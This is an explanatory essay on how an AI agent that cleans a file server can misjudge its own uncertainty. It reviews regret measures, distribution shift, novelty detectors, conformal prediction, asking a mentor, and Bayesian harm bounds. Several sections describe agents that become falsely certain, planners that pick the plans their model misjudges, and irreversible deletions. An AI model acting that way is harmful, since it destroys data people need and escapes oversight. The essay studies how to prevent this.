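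Calculating regret requires the true probabilities, so the experiments used images that many people had labelled. CIFAR-10H, for example, has about fifty labels for each of 10,000 photographs. If 30 of 50 people call a blurry animal a cat and 20 call it a dog, the estimated probabilities are 60% and 40%. A model that predicts these probabilities has no regret, even though it is quite unsure, while one that predicts 99% cat and 1% dog has a regret of 1.7 bits under logarithmic loss. Because regret compares a prediction with the best possible one, it includes errors that occur when none of the model's hypotheses is true. Disagreement among hypotheses can miss these errors.

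The researchers ranked fourteen methods, including deep ensembles, by how well each method's estimate of ignorance identified the cases with high regret. They then ranked the same methods on three tests that are more commonly used. The table shows how closely each ranking matched the regret ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. DCIC is a group of image collections on subjects such as plankton and trees, and APPA-REAL contains guesses of people's ages from photographs.

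| Test | CIFAR-10H | DCIC, median | APPA-REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting unfamiliar inputs, fairly similar | 0.18 | 0.21 (all kinds) | 0.64 |
| Detecting unfamiliar inputs, very different | 0.04 | – | 0.47 |
| Choosing which examples to label next | 0.18 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Declining cases to reduce errors | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

A method that does well at detecting unfamiliar images can therefore be poor at identifying where its predictions are worse than they could be. Paplhám and colleagues explain that the ideal score differs from test to test. A method for detecting unfamiliar inputs should measure how much more common an input is outside the training distribution than within it, which doesn't depend on the loss from a wrong prediction. A method for choosing examples to label should measure how much a new label would improve the model on all future cases. Even the true regret was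 a poor guide to which examples to label, and on DCIC it was generally no better than choosing at random.

This makes some of the evidence for ensembles less useful to the server agent. The main test of CreDRO measured how well it separated familiar photographs from unfamiliar ones, and the results may be weak evidence of whether it would flag the right folders.

The close match in the last row arises because, on most of these datasets, the cases with the highest total error also had the highest regret. A method could therefore do well on both tests without separating ignorance from chance. On two datasets where total error and regret differed more, combining a method's separate estimates of chance and ignorance was only 4% and 9% better than using its best single estimate, and the results remained far from ideal. The researchers also question the earlier inference that a method has failed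 if its two estimates are strongly correlated. On CIFAR-10H, the true values had a correlation of 0.87, so accurate estimates would be correlated too.

The regret test can't be run on the server's own records, because each folder can be deleted only once and so has only one outcome. For the decision to delete without asking, total error is what matters, since a lost file does the same harm whether the error came from the agent's ignorance or from chance. Designers can measure total error with the risk–coverage curve, which needs only one known outcome per folder.

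## How the classification fails in novel situations

The risk–coverage curve and the conformal guarantee both apply to folders like those in the test sample. A novel situation is a case unlike those, such as the finance directory for an agent that has only worked in temporary folders. An agent can be falsely certain about a novel case because none of its hypotheses is true, because its network extrapolates, because its planner selects cases where the model is wrong, or because its own earlier actions have changed the cases it meets.

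### When every hypothesis is wrong

The enumeration algorithm labelled the clerk's year-end files as certain because its hypotheses all made the same wrong prediction. A Bayesian agent can make this mistake gradually, becoming more certain of a wrong prediction as it gathers data.

Suppose one deletion in 200 removes a finance folder. Deleting a finance folder always destroys something needed, and all other deletions are harmless. The agent doesn't distinguish finance folders from others. It considers only two hypotheses, that 0.1% of all deletions are destructive or that 2% are, and initially finds them equally likely. Both are wrong, because the overall rate is 0.5%.

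| Deletions in the log | Destructive | Probability of the 0.1% hypothesis | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 70% | 0.68% |
| 2,000 | 10 | 99.97% | 0.10% |
| 20,000 | 100 | almost 100% | 0.10% |

After 200 deletions, the predicted risk is above the 0.4% threshold, so the agent asks. After 2,000, it deletes without asking, even though the true average risk is still 0.5% and the risk for a finance folder is 100%. By then, its measured ignorance is also close to zero, because it assigns almost all the probability to one hypothesis.

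Berk proved in 1966 that, under fairly general conditions, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth, even if none of them is true. "Closest" here means giving the data the highest probability on average, without regard to harm. In the example, the posterior concentrates on the 0.1% hypothesis whenever the true rate is below about 0.64%, including some rates at which the agent should ask.

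The posterior can behave worse than this. In 2017, Grünwald and van Ommen described simple regression problems in which the model assumed that all data points were equally noisy, though some were much noisier than others. As the data grew, the posterior moved towards more complicated models that predicted worse. Their remedy is to take the probability each hypothesis assigns to the data and raise it to a power below 1, so that the agent learns more slowly. With a power of 0.1, the 2,000 deletions would count as 200, and the server agent would still ask. But if the power stayed at 0.1, 20,000 deletions would make the agent as falsely certain as 2,000 did without the remedy.

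If the designers let the agent consider every possible failure rate, it would settle on 0.5% and ask about every folder, although 199 in 200 are harmless. To tell the dangerous folders from the rest, it needs a hypothesis that links the danger to the finance department.

### When the network extrapolates

Many neural networks are built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. A network of such units divides its inputs into a finite number of regions, and its output is a linear function within each region. If you start at the origin and keep moving in one direction, you eventually enter a region that you never leave. From then on, the gap between the scores of the top two classes normally grows linearly with distance from the origin.

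With two classes and a score gap g, the network's confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−g)), which approaches 100% as g grows. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, for any number of classes, confidence approaches 100% as an input moves away from the training data in almost any direction, under a condition that ordinary training is very unlikely to violate.

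Suppose the server's log has no file older than two years, and the network has learned that older files are less likely to be needed. The gap between "unneeded" and "needed" grows by 1.5 for each year of age.

| Age of the file | Score gap | Predicted chance that somebody needs it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 3 | 4.7% |
| 4 years | 6 | 0.25% |
| 8 years | 12 | 0.0006% |

The eight-year-old file could be the deeds to the company's building. Its predicted risk is below even the 0.001% threshold for the accounts, but the network was trained on nothing nearly as old. Temperature scaling would not prevent this, because a temperature of 2 halves every gap between logits, so the same forecast would appear at 16 years instead of eight.

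Hein and colleagues also showed that this does not happen in a radial basis function network, where each training example affects only nearby inputs. As inputs get further from the data, the network's confidence falls towards an even split among the classes.

Their theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values are bounded. To see how much of the problem remains for images, they measured the average confidence of a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. They compared ordinary training with ACET, which also trains the network to be unsure about random noise and about the nearby images where it would otherwise be most confident. With ten classes, the lowest possible confidence is 10%.

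| Images | Average confidence, ordinary training | Average confidence, ACET |
|---|---|---|
| New CIFAR-10 photographs | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs of other objects | 76.4% | 76.4% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 26.3% |
| Random noise | 82.5% | 10.0% |
| Noise adjusted to raise confidence | 100% | 11.2% |

ACET worked well on images that looked nothing like the training photographs, but made no difference on photographs of unfamiliar objects. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) later addressed the same problem by adding an extra class, and proved that, in a ReLU network, this class's probability dominates the others for inputs far enough from the training data. That would help with the eight-year-old deeds if they are far enough from the training data, but would help little with a finance folder that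 closely resembles a temporary one.

### When the planner selects the mistakes

An agent that chooses among many plans doesn't meet a random sample of situations. Suppose it considers 1,000 plans for clearing the server, of which 50 are unsafe. A detector misses 5% of the unsafe plans and wrongly stops 5% of the safe ones. On average, 2.5 unsafe plans and 902.5 safe ones get through.

If the agent picked one of these 905 plans at random, it would have about a 0.28% chance of picking an unsafe one, which is below the 0.4% threshold. Designers who tested the detector on a random sample of approved plans would therefore find it good enough. But the agent picks the plan that its model rates highest, which favors plans whose harm the model has failed to predict. If these errors put every unsafe plan at the top of the ranking, the agent will choose an unsafe plan whenever at least one gets past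 the detector. If the detector's misses are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

Reducing this to 0.4% would require a detector that misses no more than about one in 12,500 unsafe plans. The designers could also limit the search. If the agent considered only ten plans drawn at random from the same mixture, the chance that the detector missed an unsafe one would be 2.5%, but the best of ten would usually free less space than the best of 1,000.

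These figures are for the worst case, in which the model's errors all favor unsafe plans. If the errors were unrelated to safety, the risk would stay near 0.28%. MOReL's results without the HALT safeguard suggest that selection does matter in practice. A detector built from the same model as the planner is a weak defence, because a mistake that makes a plan look valuable can also make it look familiar. Designers should therefore test the detector on the plans the planner chooses, not just on typical ones.

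### When the agent's own actions change the cases

A label can be correct when the designers test it and wrong by the time the agent uses it. Suppose the server holds 200 folders and one duplicate of each, and somebody needs one in ten. Before the agent starts, deleting any single folder is harmless because the other copy survives, and every test case confirms this.

The agent then deletes folders in random order. After 16 deletions, there is a 4% chance that it has already deleted the next folder's twin, and so a 0.4% chance that deleting the next folder destroys the last copy of something needed. That risk rises to 1% after 40 deletions and 5% after 200. The remaining folders have the same names, ages and contents as before, so an agent that looks only at those features will continue to label every deletion certain.

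Here the designers could have the agent check for a surviving copy before each deletion, but only if they anticipated the problem. An agent can also change its surroundings in ways that are harder to track. For example, if staff notice that files disappear from temporary folders, they may start keeping drafts in folders that used to contain only rubbish.

Stuart Armstrong (2020) argues in *If I were a well-intentioned AI... II* that an agent that acts can push its surroundings into unfamiliar states much more easily than an image classifier can, especially if it seeks extreme results to maximize its reward. Selection and drift can therefore reinforce each other. The planner may choose an action because the model overestimates how good its outcome will be, and that action then takes the agent further from the cases on which the model was tested. The essay reports no measurements.

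### How uncertainty estimates perform under shift

A distribution shift is a difference between training cases and later cases. In a large early comparison, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues distorted photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of intensity. They also imitated changes in online advertising by replacing some of each advertisement's descriptive labels with random ones. The table shows the median expected calibration error across versions of the shifted data, and the 75th percentile, which a quarter of the versions exceeded.

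| Data | No adjustment, median / 75th percentile | Temperature scaling | Ensemble of ten networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.127 / 0.288 | 0.049 / 0.180 | 0.037 / 0.110 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.102 / 0.164 | 0.072 / 0.129 | 0.032 / 0.053 |
| Advertisements | 0.097 / 0.135 | 0.113 / 0.149 | 0.100 / 0.141 |

Every method became less reliable as the shift grew. Temperature scaling worked well on ordinary test images, but good calibration on those images didn't usually carry over to shifted ones. On the advertisements, temperature scaling made the error larger. Ensembles did best on the photographs, where five networks gave most of the benefit, but ensembles had no advantage in calibration on the advertisements.

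Cases from new categories were harder. The researchers trained networks to recognize ten classes of bacteria from their DNA, then mixed in sequences from 60 other classes. Among sequences classified with at least 90% confidence, even the best method got fewer than 65% right.

Ovadia and colleagues also doubled the number of filters in some of their image networks, but this improved neither accuracy nor calibration at medium or high levels of distortion. This is weak evidence about the effect of scale, because the networks were small by current standards and had not been pretrained on large amounts of other data.

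In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested much larger models. They compared 54 image models with different designs and pretraining, and found that larger models trained on more varied data were generally better at separating familiar images from novel ones. This improvement was very slow when the novel images resembled the familiar ones. The largest model in their main comparison, ViT-G/14 DINOv2, had learned from images gathered across the internet. They trained a simple linear classifier on its internal descriptions of both familiar and novel images, which gave the classifier information that no real detector would have. The classifier's ranking score was still below 0.95, and the best practical method did considerably worse.

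Li, Lu and colleagues go too far in calling the remaining error irreducible, since a more flexible classifier might have found differences that a linear one missed. Still, the gap between the linear classifier and the practical methods shows a real weakness in those methods. More data can even make detection worse. In another experiment, the researchers estimated ignorance from uncertainty about the weights in a network's last layer. As they added familiar examples, this uncertainty shrank and the detector became worse at recognizing novel images. The same thing happened to the Bayesian server agent, whose uncertainty disappeared as its log grew.

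The 2026 results on car designs and programming agents are no more reassuring, although the programming tests did not compare familiar tasks with unfamiliar ones. Scale has improved novelty detection in image models, but these experiments give little reason to think it has made an agent's confidence reliable in unfamiliar situations. None of the experiments measured how well a current language-model agent is calibrated under a controlled shift.

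### Whether a detector can learn what is novel

One remedy is to add a separate detector that flags unfamiliar cases, so that the agent asks about them regardless of its forecast. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. It is difficult because the detector has to recognize novel cases after seeing only familiar ones.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, investigated when a detector can learn to distinguish novel cases from familiar ones. They call detection learnable if, as the data grow, some algorithm's error approaches the lowest error its class of rules can achieve, at a rate that holds for every pair of familiar and novel distributions under consideration. Their extended paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), proves that no algorithm can do this if any pair is allowed, because the two distributions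 may overlap. If a folder with a certain description could come from either group, the right label depends on how common each group is, and the detector has no data about the novel one.

Even when familiar and novel cases don't overlap, a detector can't always tell them apart. Suppose the 200 folders in the log are between 1 and 10 megabytes, and the next is 10.5. In one company, ordinary folders go up to 12 megabytes. In another, everything above 10.2 comes from a department the agent has never dealt with. Both companies could produce the same log, so no detector can give the right answer in both. For fully connected neural networks, Fang and colleagues prove that detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. If the agent describes folders by eight yes-or-no properties, for example, there are only 256 kinds, and it could eventually see nearly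 every kind that commonly occurs.

In reply, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) use a weaker standard in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. The detector must eventually succeed, but the amount of data it needs can depend on the situation and can't be known in advance. They prove that ruling out overlap between novel and familiar cases is still not enough, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. But detection is possible if every novel case is more than a known distance τ from every familiar one, or if the cases don't overlap and the probability density of one group changes smoothly at a known rate.

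With a known distance τ, their method accepts a new case only if it lies within τ of a case in the data. Such a detector never accepts a novel case. Its only errors are needless questions, but it can ask a great many of them. Suppose every dangerous folder differs from every familiar one by more than a tenth of the scale on at least one feature. To accept all the familiar folders, the agent may need one example in each cell of a grid with ten divisions per feature, which is up to 1,000 examples for three features and ten billion for ten.

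Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well in practice because real data are better separated than the worst case. This is plausible for photographs of cats and aircraft. The server's designers would have to supply a value for τ, which would be as hard to justify as the constants in SafeOpt. If the clerk's year-end file has the same recorded age and location as a worthless temporary file, the distance between them is zero, and no value of τ will let a detector tell them apart.

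### What novelty detectors measure

Li, Lu and colleagues also object that common detectors don't measure novelty. Some measure how uncertain a classifier is about its label, and others measure how far a case lies from the training data in the network's internal representation. Both measures come from a network that learned only to separate the familiar classes, so the network may have ignored the features that make a novel case different.

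In one experiment, a network trained to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks reached 95% accuracy. When it was shown dogs, its internal descriptions of them almost entirely overlapped with those of cats. A detector based on distance had a ranking score of 0.537 for separating dogs from the familiar classes, barely better than guessing. Across 14 larger image models, detectors based on label uncertainty were set to accept 95% of familiar images. On average, they also accepted more than 60% of novel ones.

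Detectors also flagged familiar but ambiguous cases. Classifiers gave uncertain predictions for photographs that showed several objects, even though such photographs were common in the training data. The ranking score for separating these photographs from novel images was only about 0.6.

The researchers found problems with the usual repairs too:

- Training a network to be unsure about a collection of unrelated images improved detection on most tests, but lowered its accuracy on distorted versions of familiar images by more than 10%.
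- An extra class for "anything else" worked only if its examples resembled the novel cases. With keyboards and porcupines as the familiar classes and cups and skyscrapers as "anything else", the network recognized bottles and cans as novel but not hamsters and mice.
- Combining distance with label uncertainty helped with some models and image collections but not others.

An agent could instead model how probable each input is among familiar cases and flag the improbable ones. This provides only half of the ratio that Paplhám and colleagues identify as the ideal score, because it omits how common the input is among novel cases. In an example from Li, Lu and colleagues, familiar values follow a bell curve centered on 0 and novel values follow one centered on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar values flags anything far from 0 in either direction and has a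 ranking score of 0.86. A badly wrong model that places the familiar values far below 0 flags only high values and scores 0.92.

A defender could answer that an imperfect detector can still be useful, and that the agent should care whether its prediction is wrong, not where the case came from. Some of the failures that Li, Lu and colleagues report are harmless by that standard. They trained the language model BART to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested it on two other collections of text. Detectors set to accept 95% of familiar examples accepted at least 92% of the new ones. One of those collections, SNLI, uses the same task and labels, so BART could have answered many of its examples correctly.

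This defence supports treating a detector's warning as one reason to ask, but not treating the lack of a warning as a reason to delete. The detector may flag a harmless folder of holiday photographs because the file format is new, and miss the clerk's file, which is needed but looks familiar. It can catch files whose recorded properties are very unusual, such as the eight-year-old deeds, but not the last copy of a duplicated folder, because the folder's own description hasn't changed.

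### Conformal prediction under shift

Split conformal prediction does not require a correct hypothesis, but new cases must be exchangeable with the calibration cases. Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019, relaxes this requirement by weighting each calibration case by the ratio of how common cases of that kind are now to how common they were before.

Suppose 990 of 1,000 calibration folders were temporary and ten belonged to finance, but half of the folders the agent now encounters belong to finance. Each temporary folder gets a weight of about 0.5, and each finance folder gets 50. The results depend mostly on the ten finance folders, and the 1,000 cases are only as informative as about 40 equally weighted ones. For a new finance folder, the method can't give a useful answer at any error limit below 4.8%. Lowering that limit to 0.4% would require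 about 12,450 calibration folders.

To use the method, the agent also has to know the weights, which means knowing how the mixture has changed. The method assumes that finance folders are as likely to be needed now as they were during calibration, so it would fail if the agent calibrated in June and worked in January. If the calibration set has no finance folders, their weight is infinite and there are no examples to apply it to.

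Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, makes no assumption about the shift. It corrects itself after each case instead:

ε_next = ε_now + γ(ε_target − miss)

Here ε_now is the error limit the agent uses for the current case, miss is 1 if the prediction set left out the true outcome and 0 otherwise, and γ sets how quickly the limit changes. With a target of 0.4% and γ = 0.01, a single miss pushes the limit below zero. The set then includes every outcome, so the agent asks about roughly the next 150 folders before it relies on its predictions again.

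The method guarantees that the share of misses approaches the target over time, even if an adversary chooses the cases. With these settings, it takes about 25,000 cases to guarantee that the share is within 0.4 percentage points of the target. The method suits tasks such as forecasting tomorrow's electricity demand, where the answer arrives within a day and one bad forecast does limited harm.

Neither condition holds for deletions. A 0.4% target allows one loss in 250 cases, whether the agent loses a holiday photograph or the accounts. The correction also requires the agent to find out about its mistake. When the agent asks, it learns the answer at once, but when it deletes a folder it labelled certain, it may not hear of the mistake until the next year-end. At 20 deletions per working day, it could make about 5,000 more by then, all with the same faulty limit.

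## Acting when the classification may be wrong

Labelling an outcome uncertain affects what an agent does only if the agent has a rule for acting on the label. *Inverse Reward Design*, a 2017 paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, describes a robot whose designer was thinking of grass and dirt paths when writing its instructions. The robot then comes to lava, which the instructions don't cover. Suppose the robot thinks that crossing the lava is equally likely to gain or lose 100 points, and that going around it loses 4. Crossing has an expected value of zero, which is better than losing 4, so a robot that maximizes expected value will cross even if it has correctly labelled the outcome uncertain. The label doesn't change its choice because the expected value already includes that uncertainty.

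If the robot could ask about the lava for 1 point, it would cross only when crossing was good. Its expected value would then be 47 points, so even a robot that maximizes expected value would ask. A robot that planned for the worst case would go around without asking. The cost rule is also a response of this kind, but it depends on a probability that may be wrong.

### What each response takes for granted

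| Response | What it presupposes | How it can fail on the server |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a mentor (a person or trusted policy) | The mentor knows the answer and can give it in time | The only clerk who knew the files has left |
| Do nothing | The present state is safe and will stay safe | The disk fills up and tonight's database job stops |
| Try a reversible test first | The agent can undo the test, and the test will reveal any harm | A payroll program can't find a folder that the agent has moved |
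| Plan for the worst plausible case | The truth is among the plausible cases, and some action is acceptable in all of them | No hypothesis mentions the year-end |
| Pass the step to a stronger model | The stronger model is right where the weaker one is wrong | Neither model can tell that these are the only copies |

KnowNo uses the first response, and MOReL's imaginary HALT state is a version of the fourth.

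Whether doing nothing is safe depends on the task. A car that stops in the fast lane whenever it is unsure may be more dangerous than one that keeps going. On the server, the staff know roughly what happens when nobody deletes anything, so they can judge in advance how long the agent can safely wait.

A reversible test can make the threshold much less strict. Suppose the agent moves a doubtful folder to a holding area for 13 months and deletes it only if nobody has asked for it. Storage wastes half a unit, and restoring a folder that somebody needs takes 2 units of staff time. If p is the probability that somebody needs the folder, moving it has an expected loss of 0.5 + 2p, compared with 1 for asking. Moving is better than asking whenever p is below 25%, whereas deleting outright is better than asking only when p is below 0.4%.

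The agent can also move every folder this way, including those it labels certain. This helps when the agent is wrongly certain, because the other responses usually start only after it labels an outcome uncertain. However, the server then has to store 13 months of unwanted files.

However, calling an action reversible is itself a prediction about its outcome. If the payroll program fails on Friday night because the folder has moved, moving the folder back on Monday won't get people paid on time. Researchers seldom test whether agents can make this kind of prediction. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that use computers or control robots, lists irreversibility among five constraints on physical action. Of the 64 benchmarks in the survey, only five explicitly assessed whether an agent can anticipate the effects of its actions, and three whether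 it can verify the result afterwards. An agent needs both abilities to run a reversible test.

### Passing a step to a stronger model

*ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) tested the last response in the table. A small language model proposes each action, and the program calculates an uncertainty score from the probabilities the model gave to the words of that action. If the score is above a threshold, a larger model chooses the action instead, and the agent carries out that choice without a further check.

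The researchers set the threshold on 100 practice runs, aiming for five calls to the large model per run. They then tested the agent on 400 runs of ALFWorld, the simulated household, each limited to 50 steps. The table shows results for their best score, which is based on the average log-probability per word or word fragment.

| Who chose the actions | Successful runs | Calls to the large model | Total price |
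|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-80B alone | 68.3% | 0 | $9.22 |
| Qwen3-80B, with GPT-5.2 at random steps | 77.0% | 1,487 | $14.15 |
| Qwen3-80B, with GPT-5.2 when uncertain | 80.8% | 1,447 | $16.25 |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 78.3% | 9,898 | $45.21 |

The agent did as well as the large model while calling it about 15% as often. But calling the large model at random steps produced about 70% of the improvement, so most of the benefit came from using it at all rather than from choosing when to call it. Calling it based on uncertainty did 3.8 percentage points better than calling it at random. That difference is about 1.3 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance, although Piatrashyn and colleagues report that uncertainty-based calling did better with every pair of models they tried. On MiniGrid, a simpler world of rooms and doors, the combination succeeded in 95% of runs, compared with 99% for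 GPT-5.2 alone.

The uncertainty scores were only moderately good at finding mistakes. Among 2,411 steps that GPT-5.2 had judged right or wrong, the best score rated a wrong step as more uncertain than a right one 71% of the time. With Llama4-Maverick, a small model that was poor at MiniGrid, calls for help were spread almost evenly over the run. The researchers attribute this to the model being too weak at the task for its confidence to be a reliable guide.

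In ALFWorld, most calls to the large model came late, because the small model became more uncertain only after it had made a mistake. Lin and colleagues found that agents in the same household environment usually made their first mistake in the first third of a run. A late call can sometimes still rescue a task such as finding a mug, even at step 40, but the large model can't reverse an action such as deleting a file.

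### Asking a mentor when a mistake can be final

An agent that faces irreversible harm can't learn by trying everything. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* illustrates this with a choice between two unmarked actions, one leading to high reward forever ("Heaven") and the other to low reward forever ("Hell"). Nothing the agent has seen distinguishes the two actions, and it may be unable to undo its choice, so it needs information from another source, such as a mentor.

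Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study how often such an agent has to ask. At each step t, the agent sees an input x_t and either chooses an action or has the mentor choose. The payoff μ_t is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. Multiplying the payoffs gives the chance of getting through the whole run, and the agent's regret is how far it falls short of the mentor:

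regret = (product of the mentor's payoffs) − (product of the agent's payoffs)

The agent never observes a payoff, because in practice people see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. It learns only from what the mentor does when the agent asks.

They also assume local generalization, which means that the mentor's action in one case is nearly as safe in a similar one. If the agent is in case x and copies the mentor's action from case x′, the chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most a constant L times the distance between the two cases.

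Even with this assumption, the general result is negative. Suppose an agent makes a million decisions and asks the mentor about 1,000 of them. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe, and knowing which one reveals nothing about the other sections. With L = 1, the wrong action carries a risk of at most 0.005%, and 0.0025% on average. In at least 9,000 sections the agent never asks, so it has to guess and is wrong about half the time. It therefore makes about 450,000 slightly risky decisions, and its chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor would have been certain to survive.

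Plaut and colleagues prove that if an agent's rate of asking falls to zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1 as the run gets longer, even if it knows L and all the inputs in advance. To avoid near-certain catastrophe in the worst case, the agent has to keep asking at a steady rate.

### When the rate of asking can fall to zero

The result changes if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. The class must have either a finite Littlestone dimension, which limits how many mistakes a learner has to make, or a finite VC dimension with inputs that aren't too concentrated on a few values. Then the regret and the rate of asking both go to zero as the planned length of the run grows.

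*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, a sequel by an overlapping team, proves this with a simple procedure:

1. A default learner proposes the action it expects the mentor to take.
2. The agent looks through the unfamiliar cases it has already asked about and finds the nearest one in which the mentor took that action.
3. If that case is more than a distance ε away, the agent asks and does what the mentor does.
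4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. It also asks at random steps, so that the default learner keeps improving.

When the agent acts without asking, the mentor has taken the same action in a case within distance ε of the current one, so by local generalization a mistake adds a risk of at most Lε. If the default learner makes at most R mistakes, the total added risk is at most LεR. With L = 1, ε = 0.001 and R = 10, this bound is 1%. A smaller ε reduces the risk but makes more cases count as unfamiliar, so the agent asks more often.

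The sequel also shows that an agent with this guarantee earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. If the agent's actions have only a small chance of ever leading it somewhere worse than the mentor's would have, the total reward it loses is roughly that chance times the length of the run, so the average loss per step also goes to zero.

The number of questions can still be very large. When n features describe each case, the limit on questions over T steps grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The table ignores constants, so it shows only how the limit scales.

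| Number of features | Share of steps with a question, in a million steps | Steps before the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 3 | 18% | 10¹⁶ |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

At 20 deletions per working day, the server agent would take about 200 years to make a million decisions. The sequel says the method isn't ready for practical use and suggests that starting with recorded examples could greatly reduce the number of questions.

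The guarantee fails if the agent labels unfamiliar cases familiar, but not if it labels familiar cases unfamiliar, because that error only leads to another question. The sequel says that the algorithm relies on computing distances perfectly, and compares this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar cases. Suppose the default learner would make ten mistakes, all in unfamiliar cases where the wrong action is fatal. With a perfect detector, the agent would ask every time. If the detector had an independent 5% chance of missing each case, the chance of catastrophe would be about 40%.

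Measuring distances perfectly doesn't help if the features are wrong. In the sequel's example, a 3-millimetre spot on an X-ray usually carries a similar risk to a 3.1-millimetre one. If the risk jumped at 3 millimetres, local generalization would fail under a description that treated size as an ordinary number. It fails completely for the clerk's year-end file, which can be at distance zero from a worthless temporary file.

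### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, don't use distances. Their agent starts with a countable list of world models, each a complete description of how the environment responds to actions, and a prior probability for each. It has a similar list of policies that the mentor might be following. At each step it does the following:

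1. It takes the most probable world models, in order, until their total probability exceeds a setting β, such as 99%.
2. It finds the plan whose expected reward is highest in the worst of those models.
3. It draws one world model and one mentor policy at random, according to its current beliefs, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world.
4. If the mentor would do better than the agent's worst case by more than a random positive margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses if the agent's worst case is zero.

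Over time, this agent's policy does at least as well as the mentor's, and the probability that the agent asks goes to zero. Both results hold only eventually, with no limit on how long that takes.

Their safety theorem concerns unprecedented events, meaning anything that hasn't happened yet in the agent's history, such as deleting a finance folder. Let w be the prior probability of the true world model. Now imagine a copy of that model which is identical until the event happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards, and let c be the copy's prior probability divided by w. The probability that the agent never causes the event for the first time is at least

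1 − (1 − β)/(c × w)

The proof relies on the copy being impossible to eliminate with evidence before the event happens. On the server, the copy predicts every harmless deletion in the temporary folders exactly as well as the true model does, so the ratio of their probabilities doesn't change. As long as the copy remains among the most probable models, the worst case for deleting a finance folder is zero, so the agent does something else or lets the mentor decide.

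An unlucky run of evidence can still make both models look improbable. Doob's martingale inequality limits this risk. The chance that the true model's probability ever falls to 1/k of its starting value is at most 1/k, so the chance that it ever falls to a hundredth is at most 1%.

The designers only need a model class rich enough to include the copy, so they don't have to describe the disaster or even think of it. "Rich enough" means that a program within the class's time and memory limits could check whether the event had happened. But β may have to be extremely close to 1. If w is 1% and c is one in a thousand, a 99% guarantee requires β to be 99.99999%. Cohen and Hutter point out that letting the mentor act first for a while would raise w, but no practical program can compute the agent's beliefs for a rich class.

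A wrong label can't undermine the theorem, because the agent doesn't use labels to decide when to be careful. But the proof requires the true world model to be in the model class. An approximation may also lose the copy that predicts disaster in the finance directory. For example, when five networks are trained on the server's log, no example in the log trains any of them to predict disaster there. The theorem relies on the model class containing that prediction from the start.

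The protection also lapses once the event has happened. If the mentor deletes one old finance folder without harm, deleting finance folders is no longer unprecedented. A narrower event, such as deleting a finance folder from the current year, is still unprecedented, but its copy may have a lower prior probability and so need a higher β.

### Limiting the probability of harm

Another approach is to have a separate program estimate the harm from an action that the agent proposes. Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, prove limits on the true probability of harm using only the hypotheses that such a program can consider. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds at every step and for every possible action:

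true probability of harm ≤ max over i of [P(i | data) × P(harm | i)] / (δ × P(i*))

Here i is any hypothesis, i* is the true one and P(i*) is its prior probability. The proof again uses the fact that the true hypothesis's posterior probability is unlikely ever to fall below δ times its prior. Because the true hypothesis is unknown, the program takes the maximum over all hypotheses.

This limit is loose. Suppose two hypotheses have equal priors, δ is 1%, and the data have made the program almost certain of the hypothesis that predicts a 0.1% chance of harm. Dividing 0.1% by 0.005 gives a limit of 20%.

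A second result gives a tighter limit. If the program keeps every hypothesis whose probability is above a cut-off smaller than δ × P(i*), the true hypothesis stays in the set throughout, again with probability at least 1 − δ. The true risk is then no higher than the highest risk predicted by any hypothesis in the set, which is 0.1% in this example. With more hypotheses, the cut-off has to be lower. If there are 10,000 equally likely hypotheses and δ is still 1%, the cut-off must be below one in a million, so a hypothesis with a probability of only two in a million can block an action.

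These limits hold for every action at once, so searching through 1,000 plans doesn't make them less reliable. This is an important advantage over a detector tested only on a random sample of plans. But if the program only approximates the probabilities, the planner can again select the plans where the approximation is wrong.

The limits also fail if none of the hypotheses is true. The server agent that considered only failure rates of 0.1% and 2% became 99.97% sure of the 0.1% rate after 2,000 deletions. With δ at 1%, the cut-off is just under 0.5%, so the program drops the 2% hypothesis and reports a limit of 0.1%, although the true average risk is 0.5%.

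### The risk of paralysis

An agent this cautious may stop being useful. Cohen and Hutter mention an early method that always assumed the worst possible return, which Gaskett found in 2003 did more harm than good. Cohen and Hutter's own agent limits its pessimism to the most probable models, and when every plan looks worthless, it hands over to the mentor instead of doing nothing.

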